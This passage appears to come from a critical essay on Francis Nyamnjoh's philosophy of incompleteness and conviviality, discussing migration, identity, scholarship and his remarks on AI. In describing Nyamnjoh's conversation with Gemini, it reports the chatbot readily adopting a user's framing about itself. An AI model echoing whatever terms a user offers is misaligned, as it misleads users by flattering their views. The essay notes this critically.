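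Igboin, a Nigerian scholar of religion, uses Nyamnjoh's framework to make his own argument against transhumanism, the project of overcoming human limits through technology. He argues that each enhancement creates a need for another, so people and machines alike may end up in an endless cycle of upgrades. This is a fair warning to anyone who expects technology to make them complete, but it is a weaker objection to the upgrades themselves, since someone who needs new glasses every few years can still see better than before.

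Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh, who writes on AI ethics, is a different author from Francis Nyamnjoh. He works at the University of Cape Town's EthicsLab, where Francis Nyamnjoh and Jantina de Vries lead a project on incompleteness and new health technologies. According to the abstract of his 2025 Stellenbosch University seminar, *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, scholars risk tokenism when they reduce Africa's contribution to AI ethics to ubuntu, a philosophy of interdependence. Francis Nyamnjoh's idea of juju could also become tokenistic if people used it only as an African name for gadgets.

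Nyamnjoh's own later remarks on AI are brief and mostly practical. In the October 2023 lecture on healing, he reports without objection the World Health Organization's view that AI could search data on traditional medicine for treatments worth testing. In the August 2024 keynote, he tells scholars to emulate the ease with which ChatGPT moves through information while keeping "a critical eye towards its limitations". He also suggests that the universities trying to revive Lovedale Press, a historic South African publisher of isiXhosa literature, should consult "in conversation with AI", but he doesn't say what the AI would contribute. He imagines a skull of the digital era that studies the princess on social media and dating apps before deciding which body parts to borrow.

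*The Paradox of Powerful Weakness* (Nyamnjoh, 2024) includes the full text of his most direct engagement with AI, a conversation with Google's chatbot Gemini on 4 November 2024. Nyamnjoh asks the questions, and the views are mostly Gemini's. When Gemini described itself as a work in progress, he asked whether it would be comfortable as "a permanent work in progress", and what that implied about its potential to become all-powerful. He uses the same phrase elsewhere for people, ecosystems and systems of medicine, so he was inviting Gemini to describe itself as incomplete in his sense. Gemini agreed at once, but this is weak evidence for his theory because chatbots readily adopt the terms a user offers them.

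The question about power was a good one, though. A machine that its makers can always improve is incomplete in the sense that it is open to change, but that doesn't limit how powerful it might become. AI's incompleteness, which it shares with everything else, is therefore no reason to feel reassured about its power.

Nyamnjoh also asked Gemini what ideas of power characterised its designer, owner, user and consumer. Anyone assigning responsibility for what an AI does would have to divide it among these four, but he asked only about their ideas of power, and Gemini replied with generalities about creation, utility and convenience. Finally, he asked it to discuss power in the next day's American presidential election, but Gemini declined and suggested Google Search. Google had restricted its chatbot's answers about elections that year, so the refusal was better evidence of the owner's power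 than anything Gemini had said about it.

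## Conviviality as an ethic

Nyamnjoh uses conviviality to distinguish a slaveholder from a good neighbour. In the Mafeje lecture, he defines it as "recognition and provision for the fact or reality of being incomplete". Someone who recognises that they need other people but does nothing for them has done only half of what he asks.

The other half is fairly demanding. People should try to repair a damaged relationship before they end it, which he describes as "more about cobbling and less about ruptures". They should also admit their debts and share success. Nyamnjoh says that in Tutuola's novels, people can't call themselves successful until they can show how far they have included relatives, friends and fellow villagers, and the most prominent should include perfect strangers too. A passing stranger should benefit from the social life that people have built at home, even if that stranger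 will never return the favour.

He extends this welcome to strangers who aren't human and rejects the idea that humans are superior to other beings. In the lecture he doesn't explain what people owe a goat or a river, or whose claim comes first when a family is hungry. His remarks on Covid-19 make this gap more obvious. In *Uncontaining Mobility*, Nyamnjoh (2022) presents the virus's "nimble-footedness" as a lesson for those who police human movement. The virus is a non-human traveller that nobody should welcome, so regard for other beings must depend partly on the harm they do.

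Sharing success can also be a burden. Many villagers and young people in Cameroon think of migration to the city or abroad as a hunting expedition, and the migrant's family hopes for a share of the catch. In *Being and Becoming African in a Nimble-Footed World*, a lecture he gave in Prague, Nyamnjoh (2025) reports that some migrants change their phone numbers and leave online groups to escape demands they consider excessive. In an earlier lecture, which Pan African Visions (2021) published, he cites a proverb from the Cameroon Grassfields, "a child is one person's only in the womb." Children benefit from this idea while the village helps to raise them, but they may find it harder to accept once they earn a salary.

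### Why he calls it a currency

The title of the 2015 article presents conviviality as a "currency". Money lets strangers deal with one another without first becoming friends, and Nyamnjoh seems to want conviviality to do something similar for people who live among strangers. Money also has to circulate, and in the Mafeje lecture he calls life "a currency in perpetual circulation". The comparison also suggests that conviviality is vulnerable, since a currency has value only as long as other people accept it.

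Nyamnjoh writes in the abstract of *Incompleteness* that people gain potency from "the incompleteness of others". A complete being would need nothing and have no reason to deal with anyone. Suppose an anthropologist can't speak the language of the village she is studying, and a villager who speaks it has no way to publish what he knows. Together they can write a book that neither could have written alone. Afterwards both can do more than before, but they are still incomplete, and Nyamnjoh does not claim that working together makes people complete.

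Nyamnjoh needs a reason besides usefulness for the more generous parts of his ethic. If usefulness were the whole case for conviviality, people would owe it only to those who could help them, and not to a passing stranger or a dying man, which he clearly doesn't want.

### From a fact to a duty

Nyamnjoh argues that if incompleteness is the normal order of things, conviviality "invites us to celebrate and preserve" it. But death is normal too, and few people think they should celebrate it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that moral writers move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how. The word "preserve" is even stranger, because nobody can lose an inescapable condition.

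It makes more sense if the aim is to preserve the variety of people and traditions that can still learn from one another. A colonial school could never make a pupil complete, but it could punish children for speaking Acholi. If enough of them stopped speaking it, everyone else would have one fewer language to learn from.

Nyamnjoh also has a better argument for the duty itself than his wording suggests. It goes roughly like this:

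1. No person, nation or body of knowledge can become complete.
2. The belief that one is complete, or could be, licenses conquest and exclusion, because it makes other people look like inferiors or obstacles.
3. Conquest and exclusion do serious harm.
4. So people should give up the illusion of completeness and provide for one another's incompleteness.

The third premise is a moral judgement, so Nyamnjoh isn't deriving a duty from facts alone. The first premise matters less than he implies. It means that conquerors are pursuing something they can't have, but their victims would have just as good a complaint if the conquerors could have it.

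The second premise is the most doubtful. People also invade because they know they lack something, and an empire that needed no land, rubber or labour would have had much less reason to go to Africa. Nyamnjoh could reply that the illusion excused invasions motivated by need, because Europeans who thought they had become civilised by themselves could take what they wanted without feeling that they owed anyone for it. This is a good reply, and historians can test it against what colonisers wrote.

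In Prague, though, he reversed the order, saying that people chase completeness because they desire control and need to exclude others. If so, the illusion of completeness comes partly from the wish to dominate, and people could give up the illusion and still want to dominate. The two accounts are compatible, since a desire for control and a belief in one's own superiority can strengthen each other. But if both are right, changing how the powerful see themselves won't be enough, and somebody will also have to limit their power.

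### Servitude and refusal

In the Mafeje lecture, Nyamnjoh says that conviviality involves trust, equality, mutual accommodation, generosity and "privileging peace over conflict", among other things. Equality rules out slavery and casts doubt on the position of the Short Ghosts who hunt for the Flash-Eyed Mother. But incompleteness doesn't explain why people should be equal, since a master and a slave are equally incomplete, and the master may even say so with real gratitude.

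Nyamnjoh adds that if there are hierarchies, it is "reassuring to know that nothing is permanent" about them. This is less reassuring for someone at the bottom, because they may well die before the hierarchy changes.

In 1973 the social critic Ivan Illich defined conviviality as individual freedom realised in personal interdependence. If Nyamnjoh added freedom to his account, he could test a relationship by asking whether the weaker party can refuse or leave without being ruined. An apprentice who can go to another blacksmith passes this test, but the boy whom the King of Smelling Ghosts turns into a horse does not. Nyamnjoh doesn't propose this test himself, but he could easily accept it, since he objects to relationships in which one side must win everything.

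His preference for repair is also risky when the other side refuses to cooperate. A woman whose husband beats her shouldn't have to keep mending the marriage. Nyamnjoh doesn't seem to want people to submit. He praises Mafeje as a combative scholar who was "intransigent" about liberation, and he admires how Tutuola's ordinary heroes resist being made victims. But he gives no rule in the lecture for deciding when repair has failed. A rule that would fit his views is that people may fight domination as hard as they need to, provided they leave room for a decent relationship afterwards.

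He comes close to this in Prague when he discusses Thabo Mbeki's 1996 speech "I am an African". Mbeki, then South Africa's deputy president, said of the European settlers, "Whatever their own actions, they remain still, part of me." He was speaking two years after the first democratic election. In 1976, under apartheid, the same words would have sounded much more like surrender. Nyamnjoh admires the speech but points out that African migrants in South Africa have often met xenophobia instead of the welcome Mbeki described.

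Tutuola's universe is not always as hospitable to mixed beings as Nyamnjoh tends to present it. The boy who gets lost in the bush of ghosts eventually marries a ghost, and they have a son who is half ghost and half human. Both parents hate him because he does everything by halves. They crossed the same boundary when they married, but this hasn't made them more tolerant of him. However convivial the son is, he can't repair the relationship unless his parents change.

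### Frontier Africans

The son lives across a divide, like Nyamnjoh's frontier Africans, but he hardly manages to connect its two sides. Nyamnjoh cites the anthropologist Igor Kopytoff for the idea of the frontier. Kopytoff argued in 1987 that many African societies had begun on frontiers, where people leaving older communities settled and mixed.

Nyamnjoh's examples include Mafeje, who described himself as "South African by birth, Dutch by citizenship and Egyptian by domicile", and the Cameroonian saxophonist Manu Dibango, who lived in Paris and called himself a "Négropolitain", a man between two cultures. Both were celebrated men with passports and audiences, so the examples are open to the charge of elitism that Chielozona Eze and Emma Dabiri make against *Afropolitanism*, a movement that celebrates Africans at home in several countries. Nyamnjoh acknowledges their criticism in Prague.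 He responds by including movement within Africa, such as that of the poor migrants in Phaswane Mpe's Johannesburg novel *Welcome to Our Hillbrow*. That makes Afropolitanism fairer, but many of those migrants connect two worlds because they can't afford to live securely in either.

A frontier person doesn't have to be African. In his essay on James Ferguson, Nyamnjoh calls the American anthropologist "truly a 'frontier' scholar", partly because Ferguson drew on novelists as well as social scientists. Bernard Lategan, in *"Incompleteness" and the Quest for Multiple Identities in South Africa*, likewise treats the frontier African as anyone who has a certain attitude towards their own identity and other people.

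Lategan asks how South Africans can live together after a government spent decades sorting them into supposedly pure groups. He wants each person to widen the identity they already have rather than exchange it for another, so that "x or y" becomes "x and y". His main example is the novelist Amin Maalouf, who was born in Lebanon to a Christian family, grew up speaking Arabic and writes in French. Maalouf insists that he has just one identity, "made up of many components".

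Lategan concedes that children need to form a distinct identity first, and that a wronged minority often has no other basis for organising. Although an identity with firm boundaries can be dangerous when powerful people hold it, it can also be useful to weak people, so telling everyone to open up at the same time may be unfair.

The South African surveys Lategan cites give mixed support to his view that people can combine identities. Among black South Africans, a strong racial identity tended to go with a strong national one, as did a strong language identity among Afrikaans speakers. But minority groups were less likely to combine the two, and a 2012 survey found that most young people had not given up their parents' identities for a single unifying one. The last finding doesn't really count against Lategan, since he never wanted them to give anything up. The surveys are limited, though,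 because someone who is proud of being both Zulu and South African can still want every Zimbabwean deported.

Charles Prempeh runs into this problem in Modern Ghana's *Citizenship As Conviviality*, which applies Nyamnjoh's article to relations between Ghana and Nigeria. He wrote it after a series of kidnappings that many Ghanaians blamed on Nigerians, and he recalls that Ghana deported Nigerians in 1969 and Nigeria deported Ghanaians in 1983. He argues that nations create conviviality through shared stories, such as the one that connects modern Ghana with the medieval empire of the same name, though he admits that most such stories are lies. These stories may help Ghanaians get along with one another, but they do nothing to help a Nigerian in Accra. A flattering myth of common origin also closely resembles the illusion of completeness.

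### Convivial scholarship

Nyamnjoh wants universities to practise the same ethic. He proposes a convivial scholarship that has no final answers but must still be critical and evidence-based. He says it should also challenge labels that oversimplify people's lives.

Nyamnjoh wants African social scientists to learn from people with little formal education, including those whose beliefs their disciplines classify as superstition. He complains of "white-male dominated lone-rangerism" in anthropology and wants more room for ethnographers without university training, such as Tutuola with his tape recorder. He also wants disciplines to open their borders. In *Transforming African Scholarly Writing*, published by Read African Books, he calls for participatory research with new methods and objects to treating knowledge production as a purely technical matter for publishers and peer reviewers.

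A history department could act on this fairly easily by hiring people who know oral traditions, paying them properly and naming them as authors. Nyamnjoh says much more about attitudes than about such practical arrangements. Yet Fokwang points out that African scholars such as Mafeje, Amadiume and the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o had already argued for African-centred theories but had little effect on what universities teach. If good arguments were enough, theirs should have had more influence. Nyamnjoh identifies part of the reason in the pressure on African academics to seek international recognition at the expense of local relevance. A lecturer who needs foreign publications to get promoted has a good reason to keep citing foreign theorists, even if she admires Tutuola.

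In a very favourable review, Fokwang compares the book to an exorcism of Western theories and recommends it as essential reading for open-minded scholars. Writing during the pandemic, he says that popular explanations of Covid-19, from 5G phone masts to God's wrath, "have a place in the boardroom of debates" about knowledge. This could mean that researchers should find out why people believe these things, which is sensible and useful to anyone running a vaccination campaign. It could also mean that the 5G theory is a serious rival to virology, but Nyamnjoh's principles don't require that. He objects to dismissing views *a priori*, before looking at the evidence, so researchers can reject the theory once they have looked. Telling a patient that there are "no final answers" doesn't help her if she wants to know whether a phone mast made her ill.

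### Incompleteness in motion, and Geschiere's doubts

Nyamnjoh gave the Prague lecture in June 2025 at the European Conference on African Studies, and the journal *Africa* published the written version. The International African Institute's lecture series was named after Frederick Lugard, the colonial governor of Nigeria, until 2017, according to the University of Cape Town's *Prof Francis Nyamnjoh to deliver ECAS Keynote Speech* (2025).

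Nyamnjoh now describes African identity as "incompleteness in motion". Because people are incomplete, they move and meet others, and these encounters change them. He had already linked incompleteness and mobility in the 2021 lecture, and in Prague he uses this link to argue that scholars of diasporas pay too much attention to nation states. A Xhosa person who moves from the Eastern Cape to KwaZulu-Natal, the historical Zulu homeland, may be treated as an outsider there, and Nyamnjoh would count her as part of a diaspora even though she has never left South Africa.

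The link between incompleteness and movement is weaker than Nyamnjoh suggests. An oak tree depends on its surroundings but never moves, and visitors change many people who stay at home. He accepts that mobility needn't involve crossing a border, but if he counts every change as mobility, he is only repeating that incomplete beings are open to change.

Looking past the nation state doesn't necessarily make people more open, either. Nyamnjoh's example of loyalty to an ethnic homeland is Kemi Badenoch, the leader of Britain's Conservative Party, who said in an interview that she identifies with being Yoruba more than with Nigeria. In the same interview, she said that she has "nothing in common" with people from northern Nigeria and called them "ethnic enemies". Nyamnjoh quotes this but treats her mainly as evidence that people often care more about a home region than a state, although her remarks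 also show that the smaller loyalty can be just as exclusive.

In his response, Geschiere says he loves the term "nimble-footedness", which he traces in Nyamnjoh's work to a 2013 article on the Fulani of Cameroon. But he doubts that being nimble-footed can do much against closed borders. He describes people at Cameroon's roadblocks looking up fearfully at police and soldiers who will demand bribes and may use violence, and he would hardly call these people nimble-footed. Local people suffer more from this treatment than foreigners or members of the elite.

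Geschiere is uneasy about "African identity", starting with the word "identity", which comes from the Latin *idem*, "the same". He calls "multiple identity" a "linguistic monster", though Maalouf's description of one identity with many components seems to avoid this objection. Geschiere reports that his students partly changed his mind. When he lectured in Brazil in 2009 on the dangers of belonging, Latin American students objected because they associated identity with indigenous peoples' struggles for their rights. He ends by calling African identity a "beneficial notion", so he and Nyamnjoh disagree less than his doubts might suggest.

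Nyamnjoh does not appear to have published a reply, but his existing work contains parts of one. He says in Prague that he is making room for negotiation and choice in identity, without denying the places and cultures people are born into. He also proposes extending "Afropean", a word for people of African descent in Europe, to Afrikaners and other people of European descent whose primary home is in Africa. That identity would be much more open than the ones Geschiere fears, although some Afrikaners avoid calling themselves African because they associate the word with being black.

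Nyamnjoh could say of roadblocks that he has never presented movement as easy. He attacks the technologies that states use to detect, detain and deport people, and he describes Africans who cross borders despite the danger. Nimble-footedness is then partly what people do when others try to stop them. A trader who knows which officer to greet and how much money to fold into her papers is very nimble, but she still has to pay. The duty to be convivial would fall mainly on the policeman, who has the gun. But he is also the one refusing to be convivial, and he has little reason to change while he collects bribes. Better pay, fewer roadblocks and a court that hears complaints would probably help more than an appeal to his incompleteness. Nyamnjoh does address policymakers at the end of the Prague lecture, but only to urge them to embrace incompleteness and movement.
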